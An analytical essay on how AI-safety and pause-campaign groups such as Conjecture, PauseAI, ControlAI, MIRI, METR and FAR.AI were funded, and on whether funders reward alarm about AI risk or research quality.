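At the end of 2023 Conjecture had cash worth nearly $10 million. By then it had been paying staff for about two years, and it had advertised salaries to match those of the largest technology companies. It could not have done that with $10 million and still had almost all of it, so a good deal more must have come in, from investors, lenders or customers. (Conjecture kept its sales figures private.)

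The liabilities give a rough idea of how much more. They fell by £20.8 million in 2024, but cash fell by only £4.8 million, so Conjecture cannot have used cash to pay off most of what it owed. Startup investors often hand over money first and receive their shares later, and accountants may treat the money as a debt in the meantime. If that happened here, investors had put in roughly £20 million, or about $26 million, by the end of 2023. The recorded debt could be higher than the cash they paid, because accountants sometimes add interest to such agreements or revalue them.

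Conjecture filed new articles of association, the rules that govern a British company, in January 2024. Companies often rewrite these before issuing shares, so the timing is consistent with the lenders converting their debt into shares. However, Endole counts only one shareholder, though its count may be incomplete. The lenders may instead have forgiven the debt. The size of each investor's stake, the price and the dates of any later payments are undisclosed.

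### A transcription tool and a plan for safer AI

Conjecture released its first product, a transcription tool called Verbalize, in early 2023. The critics found it easy to use but no more powerful than free alternatives, and noted that several other companies already sold similar tools. They estimated that about a third of the staff were working on products. Most of Conjecture's early research was on the inner workings of language models, but in November 2022 it moved to *cognitive emulation*, a plan to build AI of limited ability that reasons as people do. People might be able to follow and check such reasoning, whereas a neural network can reach a good answer in a way nobody understands. Conjecture withheld details for fear of helping others build dangerous systems, so outsiders had little to assess. *Conjecture*, a profile by its investor Plural, describes the company as building "a new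 AI architecture" for controllable AI, so by then the safety research had apparently become part of the commercial pitch.

### Alarm, team or market?

Ian Hogarth, a partner at the European venture capital firm Plural, is the only investor whose reasons for funding Conjecture are public. Plural was not among the backers Conjecture named at its launch. Plural introduces the company by describing a "real risk" that an AI more intelligent than people would not share their preferences. But it gives a mainly commercial reason for Hogarth's involvement. It argues that people would prefer to use safer models, other things being equal, so "alignment will likely become a key feature of advanced AI systems". Plural adds that solving the problem could speed up progress across the field, which someone who wanted AI development to stop would be unlikely to see as a benefit.

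Hogarth shared some of Leahy's concern. In April 2023 he argued in the *Financial Times* for slowing the race to "God-like AI", and that June the British government chose him to lead its new taskforce on AI safety. Plural's explanation, however, contains no forecast of extinction and no deadline. Hogarth may have been drawn to the problem by the danger and persuaded to invest by the prospect of customers.

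Existing connections to the founders suggest that the team mattered to other investors. Friedman also sponsored EleutherAI, the volunteer collective that Leahy and Black helped to found. Alfour had been chief executive of Marigold, a firm of more than 30 people that developed core software for Tezos, Breitman's cryptocurrency. Both investors could therefore judge the founders by their earlier work. None of the seven backers named at the launch appears to have publicly explained why they invested, so this is a guess.

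Of Conjecture's named investors, Bankman-Fried is the most likely to have been paying for work on AI's dangers, because he also funded AI safety through grants. Yet in the month Conjecture launched, he led a $580 million investment in Anthropic, which was less pessimistic and planned to build leading AI models. That was more than twenty times what Conjecture seems to have raised in total. The gap shows how much more investors would pay for a company with a clear route to a large market. Conjecture's pessimism does not explain it, since Anthropic's founders were far more experienced and leading models are expensive to train.

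According to the critics, an experienced safety researcher recalled Leahy saying that he would tell investors Conjecture was very interested in making products, when its main focus was safety. The researcher is anonymous, and Conjecture had openly called alignment research its primary goal when it launched. If the recollection is right, though, Leahy expected products to persuade investors better than warnings would.

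Alarm about AI is also less likely to have been the main attraction for the first investors, because they committed their money before Leahy became widely known for his warnings. He signed the Future of Life Institute's pause letter in March 2023 and took part in the British government's AI Safety Summit that November. Any investment made in 2023 is harder to interpret, because ChatGPT had by then made investors eager to back many kinds of AI companies. Even so, the critics understood that Conjecture's growth had slowed that year mainly because it could not raise enough money to expand as it wished.

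### The critique of 2023

Conjecture had also sought money from people who already took AI risk seriously. According to the critics, it tried to raise a large round from investors connected to effective altruism, mostly failed, and then turned back toward ordinary venture capital. Effective altruist funders had given it much less than it asked for, and the critics thought those funders were right to do so.

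Their main complaint was about the research. They judged that all of Conjecture's published work together would not meet the standard of a workshop paper, which is lower than that of a full conference paper. They thought Conjecture often left its assumptions unclear and selected evidence that suited its claims. One well-received essay described language models as simulators that can play many characters, depending on the text they are given. The critics found this idea helpful, especially for newcomers, but thought that most specialists already had it and that the essay's bolder claims lacked rigorous support. They considered the output poor for a company with $10 million and at least 22 staff, and thought it should have found a promising line of research before hiring so many people.

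A reader objected that it was unfair to expect polished results so early, because Conjecture was making a series of quick, risky attempts in the hope that one would succeed, and had labeled much of its work as preliminary. Another reader answered that a funder still needs some reason to expect this team in particular to succeed. The critics agreed that risky research deserves time, but thought $10 million and twenty people were a lot to commit on speculation.

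The critics also doubted that a company could put safety first while its investors wanted a return. If Conjecture found a good product, a rival could copy it using a more powerful model. Conjecture would then have to train a stronger model, adding to the race it wanted to slow, or pay a leading AI company to use its model. They suggested that an independent board should take voting control once the company reached a certain value or human-level AI seemed close. At the time, the only protection against commercial pressure was that the founders could not be outvoted, and the company had no safeguard against their mistakes.

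The defender of Conjecture's research also thought the critics had no basis for assuming that the company's investors cared only about profit. After talking with people who had worked there, the defender believed Conjecture had chosen investors who understood its mission. The critics replied that investors usually want a profit, and that secondhand assurances were little reason to think these investors were different.

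The critics' most personal charges were that Conjecture's leaders had misrepresented themselves to funders and had exaggerated their standing in the field when they met government officials. The critics kept their sources confidential and acknowledged that this made it hard for Conjecture to answer. Because outsiders cannot check these charges, they deserve less weight than the criticism of Conjecture's public research.

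The critics welcomed wider public awareness of AI risk, but worried that Leahy's approach to officials and journalists was alarmist and could make the danger seem less credible. They raised this only briefly, and were more concerned about the research and Leahy's character. They wanted Conjecture to fix its governance and produce better work before it got more money, but did not ask it to lower its estimate of the risk.

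Conjecture's leaders called the post a "hit piece" and declined to answer it point by point. They agreed that their research output had been weak and said they had already acknowledged this publicly. They believed most of the post came from confidential discussions in August 2022 with about fifteen people who recommended grants and with the staff of FTX's grantmaking fund. The critics replied that at least 90% of it was based on public information and their own impressions.

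Leahy and his colleagues also thought a disagreement about strategy had motivated the attack. They had criticized effective altruists for funding and supporting OpenAI and Anthropic, and argued that anyone who wanted to slow the race should push for a ban on superintelligence instead of attacking Conjecture. The critics denied that this disagreement had influenced them. Their denial is plausible, since they shared some of the same worries about the leading companies and described OpenAI as extremely harmful. But they did recommend jobs on the safety teams of OpenAI and Anthropic over jobs at Conjecture, which was roughly Conjecture's complaint.

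### Grants for courses

Open Philanthropy recommended at least three grants to Conjecture, worth $925,514 in total. All three were for training programs, and none was general support.

| Awarded | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | $457,380 | London office space and operations for MATS |
| 2023 | $245,000 | London extension of MATS's third cohort |
| 2025 | $223,134 | Four-week AI security course |

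MATS is a program that offers talks, workshops and a mentor to people new to alignment research. It began in Berkeley, and Open Philanthropy's *Conjecture* (2022) describes the first grant as paying for a London extension. Open Philanthropy renewed that support the following year. According to Good Ventures, the last grant was for teaching twenty people how to secure advanced AI systems, at about $11,000 each.

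Open Philanthropy used these grants to pay for courses that needed a host in London, much as it paid for AI Impacts through MIRI, so they are poor evidence that it admired Conjecture's research or wanted to reward its warnings. The 2025 grant does show that it was still willing to work with Conjecture after the critique, and after Leahy had become one of the best-known people calling for a halt.

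### How the money ran out

Conjecture used £4.8 million of its cash in 2024. At that rate, the £2.86 million it had left would have lasted about seven months. It survived longer, so it must have cut its costs or found more money, perhaps from customers, investors or tax refunds. Black had left the board in December 2023, which made Leahy the only director. In March 2026 Leahy announced that the project was ending, and he moved to ControlAI, which depends on donors.

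No sale of the company or its technology appears to have become public by late 2026. At the end of 2024, Conjecture's net assets were about a fifth of the £20 million that investors had apparently put in, and it still had another year of expenses to cover. Unless it sold something valuable before it closed, the investors have probably lost most of their money.

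## How have groups that campaign for a halt fared, compared with calmer ones?

Groups that campaign for a halt, as Leahy's new employer does, have mostly raised very little. PauseAI, which organizes protests against AI companies, ran for its first three years on less than $600,000. METR, a research nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, received more than twenty times as much in 2024 alone. That gap is poor evidence that donors dislike alarming messages, because protesters and researchers need different amounts of money and ask different people for it. Comparisons between groups that do similar work are more useful, but their results are mixed.

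### PauseAI and PauseAI US

Joep Meindertsma started PauseAI in 2023 as an online chat group. It wants a binding international treaty to pause the development of advanced general-purpose AI, and it has national groups in more than 15 countries, run mostly by volunteers. Its official accounts will not include yearly income figures, because PauseAI set up its Dutch foundation on February 13, 2024, and chose a first accounting period that ran until the end of 2025. Its income of $600,000 over three years averages about $200,000 a year, less than the $300,000 a year it says it needs to survive. In June 2026 it had enough money to last until October. It hoped to raise about $1 million a year, partly to hire a fundraising director so that losing one grant would no longer force it to close.

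PauseAI's British chapter also had no funding after the end of June 2026. In *One Year of PauseAI UK*, Joseph Miller put the chapter's costs at about £100,000 a year and said PauseAI had paid all of them so far. But PauseAI itself could continue only until that date, and its national chapters were supposed to start raising their own money.

PauseAI US is a separate organization, founded and run by Holly Elmore, a former evolutionary biologist. In November 2024 it had three staff and expected to spend roughly $300,000 a year. PauseAI US (2024) told supporters that its money would run out at the end of December. Its appeal on the fundraising site Manifund raised $100,000, according to the site's page *PauseAI US*. One supporter gave a bitcoin worth $90,000, apparently about nine-tenths of the total.

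PauseAI US does not clearly meet the test for pessimism. Elmore told readers of the appeal that PauseAI had no official estimate of the chance of doom and that its members' views varied widely. She was less pessimistic than the bitcoin donor, but thought AI would be the most important issue in the world even if the risk of extinction were lower. The group's finances are therefore better evidence of how donors respond to calls for a pause than to forecasts of near-certain disaster.

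### ControlAI

ControlAI has told donors how much money it wants without disclosing how much it has. In *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget* (ASI means artificial superintelligence), Miotti, Amadori and Alfour asked for enough to brief every member of Congress and buy $16 million of advertising a year. They estimated the chance of winning an international ban at about 10% with $50 million a year and about 30% with $500 million. They said these estimates were mostly gut feeling.

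ControlAI had between 9 and 15 full-time employees in 2025 and early 2026, according to *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* (lgonza, 2026). PauseAI US budgeted about $87,000 per employee. At that rate, ControlAI's payroll would have been $0.8–1.3 million a year, not including advertising. A budget of $50 million would be dozens of times larger than that payroll.

ControlAI's Washington organization received €110,001–120,000 in gifts between February and December 2025, according to the German parliament's lobbying register (Bundestag, 2026). All or nearly all of it came from one donor, Secure Future Research, which did not restrict how ControlAI spent it. The sum would pay for little more than the staff ControlAI then had in the United States, which was about one person. Most of ControlAI's money must therefore have gone to its British organization, which does not have to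 publish its income in the same detail.

ControlAI has also made its message starker. It began in October 2023 and ran three campaigns in its first months, including one against deepfakes, but since the end of 2024 it has talked only about extinction. ControlAI (2026) reported that it employed fewer than 15 people during 2025 and then began expanding into the United States, Canada and Germany. It could hardly have expanded on a shrinking budget, so the starker message probably did not lose it funders.

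Poor results don't seem to explain why ControlAI is still small. By May 2026, 125 British lawmakers had signed its campaign statement after sixteen months of work by about three advisers. That is about 94 a year, compared with about 45 for Zero Hour, a climate campaign that lgonza considered the closest match. The comparison may be biased, since it comes from members of a community that ControlAI staff helped to found. The statement calls for binding regulation of the most powerful systems but does not mention a ban, so ControlAI won much of this support for a milder demand than its own.

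### An alarmed group that hardly needs donors

The Future of Life Institute, which called for a pause in 2023, is far richer than any of these groups. It spent $46.2 million in 2025, including $26.7 million in grants to other charities, according to its *Finances*. It did only limited fundraising that year and covered the shortfall from an endowment that comes partly from Buterin's gift of SHIB, so its budget is weak evidence of what donors now think of its warnings. Including it in an average of alarmed groups would make campaigning for a halt look better funded than it usually is.

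### Setting them beside calmer groups

METR publishes measurements of how capable AI systems are and does not campaign for a halt. It received $13.6 million in contributions for 2024 and had $8.2 million in expenses, according to ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research*. The table uses 2024 figures where they exist.

| Group | Main demand or work | Yearly money | Change since 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
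| MIRI | International halt | $0.60 million in contributions, 2024 | Down 63% |
| PauseAI | Treaty to pause AI | About $0.2 million, average for 2023–26 | New since 2022 |
| PauseAI US | Treaty to pause AI | About $0.3 million, planned spending for 2025 | New since 2022 |
| ControlAI | Ban on superintelligence | Perhaps $1 million in pay, 2025 | New since 2022 |
| METR | Testing AI systems | $13.6 million in contributions, 2024 | First separate return in 2024 |

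The last column is much less informative than it looks. Only MIRI has a figure for 2022, and its change since then depends on the end year chosen. Compared with 2022, its contributions were 63% lower in 2024 but 43% higher in 2025, when it held a fundraiser. The campaign groups have all grown from nothing, so almost any growth rate for them would be meaningless. But some donors did begin paying for a kind of work that barely existed in 2022.

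The $13.6 million METR received in 2024 may also be unusual. Its net assets at the end of the year equaled its surplus for the year, so it began 2024 with no net assets. It had grown out of another nonprofit, the Alignment Research Center, and several of its staff were also paid by a related organization that year. Some of the $13.6 million may therefore have been starting capital. METR's $5.4 million in net assets at the end of the year would have covered about eight months of its spending. MIRI received far less in 2024 but had enough to cover more than two years of its own spending.

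Like METR, the calm research group FAR.AI has raised a large sum. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* announced new money for the technical research nonprofit, which was founded in 2022. The amount is at least fifty times what PauseAI has received in total. But technical researchers are expensive because AI companies compete to hire them, while PauseAI can hold a march with volunteers. A funder who valued the two groups equally could still give FAR.AI much more.

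US law also treats campaigning and research differently. PauseAI US put its legal limit on lobbying at about 20% of its spending, which would be $60,000 of a $300,000 budget. ControlAI avoids that limit in the United States by using a 501(c)(4), a type of nonprofit whose donors cannot deduct their gifts from their taxable income. An American in the 35% tax bracket could save about $35,000 in tax by giving $100,000 to METR, but nothing by giving it to ControlAI. Miotti and colleagues also said they were not set up to take small gifts, and invited individuals to contact them about gifts of $100,000 or more. ControlAI's income therefore doesn't indicate how many ordinary people would pay for its warnings.

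Public First Action is a better comparison for the campaigners than METR, because it is also an advocacy group. It supports safeguards on AI and runs several political action committees, which spend money on elections. Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) reported that $20 million of that total had arrived in the ten days before June 30. PauseAI was then looking for $300,000 to stay open. People who want political action on AI can evidently raise a lot of money, but so far much more has gone to a group seeking safeguards than to groups seeking a halt.

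Moderation may not explain the surge in donations to Public First Action, though. Its organizers attributed the surge to anger at super PACs (committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums) that were attacking candidates who favored regulating AI. Donors who want to influence an election also have to give before it takes place, while PauseAI was asking them to support a slow effort to build a movement that wasn't tied to an election.

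### One set of judges, one year

The 2025 grant round of the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) avoids some of these problems, because the same process considered alarmed and calm groups in the same year. Twelve people assessed the applications. SFF's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists awards from a total of $34.3 million, all provided by Jaan Tallinn.

SFF also simulated a thirteenth judge, which valued each group at the average of what the twelve people thought it was worth. This judge had about $3.6 million to allot. The last column shows how much of each award came from it.

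| Group | Award | Part from the simulated judge |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI | $1,607,000 | $0 |
| FAR.AI | $919,000 | $676,000 |
| Center for AI Safety Action Fund | $772,000 | $98,000 |
| METR | $548,000 | $76,000 |
| Center for AI Safety | $289,000 | $0 |

MIRI, the most alarmed group in the table, got almost three times as much as METR and the third largest award on the whole list. But 97% of its money came from the three judges of a special track on human freedom, one of whom, Zvi Mowshowitz, had previously donated to MIRI. The six judges on the main track gave it $46,000, and the simulated judge, which averaged all twelve views, gave it nothing. FAR.AI got most of its money from the simulated judge, so its support was much broader than MIRI's.

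The average may understate what the judges thought of MIRI. Two of the twelve judges were MIRI leaders, Nate Soares and chief executive Malo Bourgon. If they entered no value for MIRI because of the conflict of interest, its average would have been a sixth lower as a result. Tallinn's decision to let them help choose where the main track's $15 million went is also a sign of trust.

SFF's method favors groups that are short of money. METR had just received $13.6 million, while MIRI was drawing down its savings, so METR's smaller award doesn't show that SFF disliked its calm approach either. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2026 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement* listed a planned $10–20 million for the main track, but MIRI got nothing for its own work in 2026. That may also be due to need, since MIRI was much richer by then.

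The Center for AI Safety falls between the two camps. In 2023 it organized a statement, signed by the heads of leading AI companies, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, but it does not campaign for a halt as MIRI does. SFF was willing to fund advocacy, and awarded more than twice as much to the Center's advocacy arm, the Action Fund, as to its research charity. The charity had already received $433,911 as an advance, so it ended up with more than its award.

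ControlAI, PauseAI and PauseAI US are not on the list, but their absence doesn't show that SFF rejected groups for campaigning for a halt. Redwood Research is also missing, and it is a research organization that studies how to use AI systems safely even if they are trying to cause harm. SFF listed only successful applicants, so any of these groups may have been turned down or may never have applied.

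### Refusals, and gifts made for the message

SFF turned down PauseAI US in 2024. The group had received several "speculation grants", which SFF makes quickly during a round, and was surprised to get nothing in the main round. So some people SFF trusted to give out money thought the group worth supporting, but the main judges preferred other uses for the money. Elmore expected feedback from SFF and promised to share what she could, but had received none when she wrote. The judges included two past donors to MIRI, so they were probably not hostile to alarm in general.

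Some of Elmore's readers suspected a conflict of interest, because Tallinn had invested in DeepMind and Anthropic, which a pause would hurt. Elmore thought he let other people choose the grants because of this conflict, and that those people might favor the industry more than they realized. Another reader doubted that Tallinn's investments had much influence on the grants. The suspicion is reasonable, but Tallinn's funding of MIRI in the next round is evidence against it.

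In *Please vote for PauseAI US in the Donation Election*, Elmore described PauseAI US as a political organization that many common sources of charitable money exclude. If she is right, the obstacle is the political nature of the work, and a campaign for mild regulation would face it too. But she was seeking funding herself, and no large funder appears to have explained publicly why it refused to fund a campaign for a pause.

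Donors have been more open about why they gave. The bitcoin donor wrote that humanity would survive the next five to ten years only if such efforts led to a worldwide moratorium, and complained that the big funders still concentrated on technical safety research. *Where I Am Donating in 2024* (2024) similarly argues that research probably won't solve the problem in time and that advocacy for a pause or slowdown is more promising. These donors chose campaigners over researchers because they were alarmed. The bitcoin donor also praised Elmore and Meindertsma, so confidence in the people mattered too.

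The clearest case of an institution funding the demand for a halt is the Future of Life Institute's $200,000 grant to PauseAI US. The institute's *PauseAI US* (2026) describes the grant as support for public awareness that emphasizes the message "Don't build powerful AI systems until we know how to keep them safe." The grant would cover about two-thirds of a year at the group's 2024 rate of spending, but it equals less than 1% of what the institute gave to other charities in 2025. The institute had called for a pause before PauseAI existed, so it was supporting an ally.

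### The groups that are missing

Any comparison of existing organizations leaves out those that closed because they couldn't raise money, which can make campaigning look better funded than it is. Suppose ten people each start a campaign for a halt. Two find rich backers and raise $1 million a year each, while the other eight raise $50,000 each and give up. The average campaign raised $240,000, but the average among the survivors is $1 million. People who never started a campaign because they expected no money are even harder to count.

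PauseAI US could have disappeared at the end of 2024. In the worst case, Elmore planned to keep it going as its only employee, as long as she could earn enough to live in the San Francisco Bay Area. Campaigns can survive for years on volunteers and one modest salary. A research group that lost most of its income would probably close, and its staff could find jobs at AI companies or universities. Some very poor campaigns therefore stay visible while equally poor research groups disappear, which makes campaigning look worse funded by comparison.

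## Do funders judge the research or the level of alarm?

Funders who have explained their gifts to MIRI mostly cited its research and record. Only Open Philanthropy clearly counted MIRI's high estimate of AI risk in MIRI's favor. But a funder's opinion of safety research often depends on how dangerous that funder thinks AI is, so the risk estimate may also have influenced funders who didn't cite it.

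### Why the two judgments are hard to separate

Judging the quality of research means judging its relevance as well as its soundness. A mathematician can check a proof without any opinion about AI's dangers, but judging how relevant the proof is to safety requires some idea of what will go wrong.

An organization's pessimism also shapes what it studies. Researchers who expect ordinary safety methods to work will try to improve them on today's systems, while those who expect them to fail will look for a different foundation, as MIRI did. A funder who calls the search for new foundations irrelevant may be rejecting the pessimism that led to it. For example, Open Philanthropy expected safety research to work best when closely tied to the most advanced systems, so it was concerned that MIRI had little contact with machine learning. That was a judgment about research, but someone who thought such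 systems could never be made safe would have had much less reason to agree.

Larks, a donor who reviews AI safety charities under a pen name, called MIRI's work "a long-shot bet that their specific view of the strategic landscape is correct" in *2017 AI Safety Literature Review and Charity Comparison*. Larks thought that if MIRI was right, it was almost irreplaceable. Larks found the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's work more conventional, and was impressed by how much the institute produced on roughly a tenth of MIRI's budget.

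A funder who thinks that catastrophe is likely and that no safety method will be ready in time also has a reason to fund a campaign instead of research. MIRI reached much the same conclusion about its own research, so a funder who turns down a research group may be at least as worried as the group.

### An example with three funders

Suppose a group is looking for a safety method to use if the ordinary ones fail. The first $100,000 has a 10-in-a-million chance of producing one, the next $100,000 has a 9-in-a-million chance, and so on. The new method matters only if relying on the ordinary ones would have led to catastrophe, so funders multiply each chance by the risk of that happening. Spending $100,000 on preventing pandemics instead would lower the chance of catastrophe by 2 in a million. Funders give to the research group as long as the next $100,000 does more good there.

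Ann and Ben agree about the research, but Ann puts the risk at 90% and Ben puts it at 30%. Ann gives $800,000 because she values the eighth $100,000 at 3 × 0.9 = 2.7 in a million and the ninth at only 1.8. Ben gives $400,000 because he values the fourth $100,000 at 7 × 0.3 = 2.1 in a million and the fifth at 1.8.

Chloe agrees with Ann that the risk is 90%, but she thinks the research is a third as likely to succeed. She values the fourth $100,000 at 7 × ⅓ × 0.9 = 2.1 in a million and the fifth at 1.8 in a million, so she also gives $400,000.

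| Funder | Estimate of the risk | Chance that the first $100,000 succeeds | Value of the first $100,000 | Grant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 90% | 10 in a million | 9 in a million | $800,000 |
| Ben | 30% | 10 in a million | 3 in a million | $400,000 |
| Chloe | 90% | 3.3 in a million | 3 in a million | $400,000 |

Ben disagrees with Ann only about the risk, and Chloe disagrees with her only about the quality of the research. Yet Ben and Chloe give the same amount, and both could honestly write that the research has limited potential to reduce the danger. Open Philanthropy reached that conclusion about Agent Foundations in 2016, and its advisors seem to have partly shared both Ben's view of the risk and Chloe's view of the research.

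### The reasons funders wrote down

Of the seven statements sorted below, two are Open Philanthropy's explanations of its 2016 and 2017 grants, one is Larks's review, and four come from the Long-Term Future Fund. Open Philanthropy's statements on its 2019 and 2020 grants added almost nothing to its earlier explanations.

Nick Beckstead, who led Open Philanthropy's review of MIRI, also ran the Long-Term Future Fund until 2018. His report *July 2018* (Beckstead, 2018) announced a $488,994 grant to MIRI and referred readers to Open Philanthropy's write-ups for his opinion of it. A committee then took over and explained a $40,000 grant to MIRI in three sentences in *November 2018* (Long-Term Future Fund, 2018). Oliver Habryka wrote by far the fund's fullest explanation, for a $50,000 grant, in *April 2019* (Long-Term Future Fund, 2019). Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, briefly explained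 a $100,000 grant in *April 2020* (Long-Term Future Fund, 2020).

| Statement | Research quality | Level of risk | Communication | Track record or values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy, 2016 | Mostly against | For | Against | For |
| Open Philanthropy, 2017 | Mixed | Unclear | None | For |
| Larks, 2017 | Mixed | Unclear | None | None |
| Beckstead, July 2018 | None | None | None | None |
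| Long-Term Future Fund, November 2018 | For | None | None | None |
| Long-Term Future Fund, April 2019 | For | None | None | For |
| Long-Term Future Fund, April 2020 | Mixed | Unclear | None | For |
| **Statements giving a clear reason** | **6 of 7** | **1 of 7** | **1 of 7** | **4 of 7** |

The November 2018 committee said only one thing about research quality, that MIRI's plans were "one promising approach to AI alignment research". Habryka thought MIRI was attempting a basic theory of intelligent agents, comparable in ambition to the work of Alan Turing or Claude Shannon. MIRI's result on logical induction had surprised him. He wasn't sure it would be useful, but he saw it as some evidence that MIRI's methods could make progress, which he had doubted.

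Toner found MIRI hard to assess because much of its work fitted no existing discipline, judging its importance required guessing how AI would develop, and MIRI kept a lot of it private. She therefore relied on indirect signs, such as the quality of recent hires and *The Journal of Philosophy*'s acceptance of a MIRI paper.

Track record and shared values always counted in MIRI's favor. Habryka gave partly because its core staff had worked on AI safety "while all the incentives pulled in other directions", before the field offered money or status. This impressed him as a sign of integrity and a reason to trust MIRI even when he couldn't see why one of its stranger decisions was right. A funder who trusts MIRI this much might also accept its view of the danger without listing the danger as a reason for the grant.

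In 2016, Open Philanthropy gave the only reason for funding MIRI that was clearly about risk. It saw MIRI as "assigning an unusually high probability to catastrophic accidents" and thought the field needed some people with that outlook. Three other statements are harder to classify. Open Philanthropy mentioned MIRI's "distinctive perspectives" in 2017, Toner mentioned its guesses about AI's development, and Larks mentioned its view of the strategic landscape, any of which could include MIRI's pessimism.

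Only Open Philanthropy commented on MIRI's style of communication. It believed some researchers avoided safety work "for fear of being associated with MIRI and its ideas".

Four statements also covered how much MIRI needed the money, which fits none of the four kinds of reason. That need explains the size of some grants better than praise does.

### Valuing the pessimist, disliking the delivery

Open Philanthropy's praise for MIRI's pessimism is compatible with its complaint about MIRI's manner. A pessimistic colleague may find flaws that others miss, but can also drive people out of the field by speaking tactlessly in public. Open Philanthropy did not object to public warnings in general, and credited MIRI with helping to publicize the alignment problem. It did not say how much any of these reasons had raised or lowered MIRI's funding.

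The Long-Term Future Fund also cared about how people presented AI safety. In April 2019 it recommended $39,000 for Robert Miles, who makes videos on the subject. The fund praised him for presenting safety as a technical problem, keeping politics out of it and not chasing the largest possible audience. MIRI would do badly by that standard, because it now seeks a mass audience and wants governments to halt AI development. However, few people were asking for a halt in 2019, and the fund may have judged such work differently since.

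### Why the size of a grant is a poor guide

In the same round, Habryka praised MIRI almost without reservation and recommended $50,000. He had serious doubts about the Center for Applied Rationality, a nonprofit that teaches reasoning skills, because its founders had left and he wasn't sure its workshops would stay as good. Yet he recommended $150,000 for it, three times as much. He thought the center might otherwise have to dismiss many of its staff, while MIRI's finances were solid. (He was also technically an employee of the center, which handled some of LessWrong's operations.)

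Habryka was uneasy about giving MIRI so little. He thought that if a few groups do most of the good, they may deserve more money even when they aren't short of it. But he found it hard to identify those groups, and worried that too much money could make a group hire too fast or lose focus. He left the question open for the next round.

The fund's largest grant to MIRI depended even less on a fresh assessment. Beckstead was giving away all the money he managed, and divided it among organizations roughly by number of staff. He suggested that they use it to save employees' time, for example by paying for childcare or better electronics. That grant makes up 72% of the money in the fund's four statements.

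The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) comes closer to a controlled comparison, because several judges consider the same application. The judges on its freedom track recommended nearly all of MIRI's 2025 award, while those on its fairness track recommended none of it. Both groups were judging the same research and warnings, so they must have differed in their priorities, their view of the risk or their opinion of MIRI. SFF did not publish reasons that would show which.

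Zvi Mowshowitz (2025), one of the three freedom judges, wrote in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* that he mainly looked for groups helping to ensure that AI does not kill everyone, and that he still valued research in the style of Agent Foundations, the kind MIRI does. He therefore brought both interests to the decision. He also said that he had too little time to investigate every promising application properly and had to rely on rules of thumb.

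In 2026, Tallinn and Moskovitz both gave money through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which lists very different amounts from the two men for the same groups.

| Group | Main work | From Tallinn | From Moskovitz |
|---|---|---|---|
| PauseAI | Campaigning for a pause | $1,017,000 | $480,000 |
| Palisade Research | Demonstrating dangerous AI behavior | $482,000 | $1,360,000 |
| METR | Testing AI systems | $2,201,000 | None |
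| FAR.AI | Technical safety research | $104,000 | $771,000 |

(Tallinn's figures include matching pledges of up to $1,426,000 for METR and $97,000 for FAR.AI.)

PauseAI's award was about two and a half times what it had raised in its first three years, so a campaign for a pause can now win substantial support from both Tallinn and Moskovitz. But the amounts don't show that either man simply prefers alarm or calm, since Tallinn gave more than Moskovitz both to PauseAI, which campaigns, and to METR, which does not. The two may have trusted different judges, or left some groups to each other or to other donors.

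### A different question for campaigners

Funders of campaigns also ask whether success would do good. Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* calls doubt about this "sign uncertainty". For example, stricter regulation in the United States and Europe might reduce the danger, or it might give an advantage to countries with lower safety standards.

Open Philanthropy illustrated the effect with a $1 million grant that has a 40% chance of producing 100 units of benefit and otherwise does nothing. Its expected benefit is 40 units. If the grant also has a 20% chance of causing 100 units of harm, the expected benefit falls to

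(0.4 × 100) − (0.2 × 100) = 20 units.

A funder could admire a campaign's staff and share their fear of AI but still refuse to fund the campaign because it might do harm. Research carries less of this risk, since a failed project usually just achieves nothing.

How much a funder fears a campaign that backfires also depends on how likely it thinks catastrophe already is. If it puts the chance at 90%, a mistaken policy can add at most 10 percentage points, whereas at 10% a mistake could add as much as 90. Caution about campaigning may therefore partly reflect a judgment that the present course is not so dangerous.

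### What funders leave unsaid

A funder's published reasons for a grant may differ from its real ones. Someone other than the grant's investigators wrote Open Philanthropy's public account of its 2016 grant to MIRI, though the investigators and MIRI's staff both reviewed it. The account was frank, but a grantmaker has reasons to be polite about a group it has chosen to fund.

The seven statements aren't independent of one another either. Beckstead relied on opinions he had helped to form at Open Philanthropy. Habryka counted support from Open Philanthropy and Tallinn among his reasons for trusting MIRI. The fund itself later received $675,000 of Tallinn's money through SFF, according to *July 2021* (Bergal, Habryka and colleagues, 2021).

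Explanations have also become shorter. In April 2020 Habryka, who had reduced the time he spent on the fund, apologized for giving less detail than before and saw only about a 40% chance that he would write longer explanations for that round or the next. In 2026 he announced Lightcone Commons, which uses SFF's method to distribute money from Tallinn, Moskovitz, the Long-Term Future Fund and others. According to *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, it aims to spend less time on evaluation and hold four rounds a year. These changes should help applicants but probably won't produce longer explanations.

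The largest gap in the evidence is refusals. The Long-Term Future Fund received more than 50 applications from smaller projects in late 2018 and named only those it funded. Mowshowitz leaves groups off his list without comment if he thinks funding them would be a poor use of money or that his full opinion would hurt them. If funders had rejected ten groups for sounding too alarmed, the seven statements would not show it, so bluntness may have hurt applicants' chances more than a count of one suggests.

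SFF lets its judges object publicly to an award. In 2025, at least one judge objected to the awards to two groups, but none objected to MIRI's. A judge who disliked MIRI's warnings could still have given it a low value without objecting publicly.

All seven statements also date from before MIRI shifted its focus to warning the public. The reasons people supported its mathematics research in 2019 may have little to do with why people support its campaign now.

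### A cleaner test

A better test would keep the research the same and change only the authors' stated estimate of the risk. A funder could collect 20 proposals, remove the authors' names, and prepare three versions of each. One version would include a 90% estimate of the chance of catastrophe, another a 10% estimate, and the third no estimate. Each reviewer would see one version of a proposal, chosen at random, and recommend a grant.

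Suppose the 90% versions received $400,000 on average and the 10% versions $300,000. The estimate would account for the extra $100,000, because nothing else had changed. Reviewers would be rewarding alarm if the versions without an estimate also received $300,000, and penalizing calm if those versions received $400,000.

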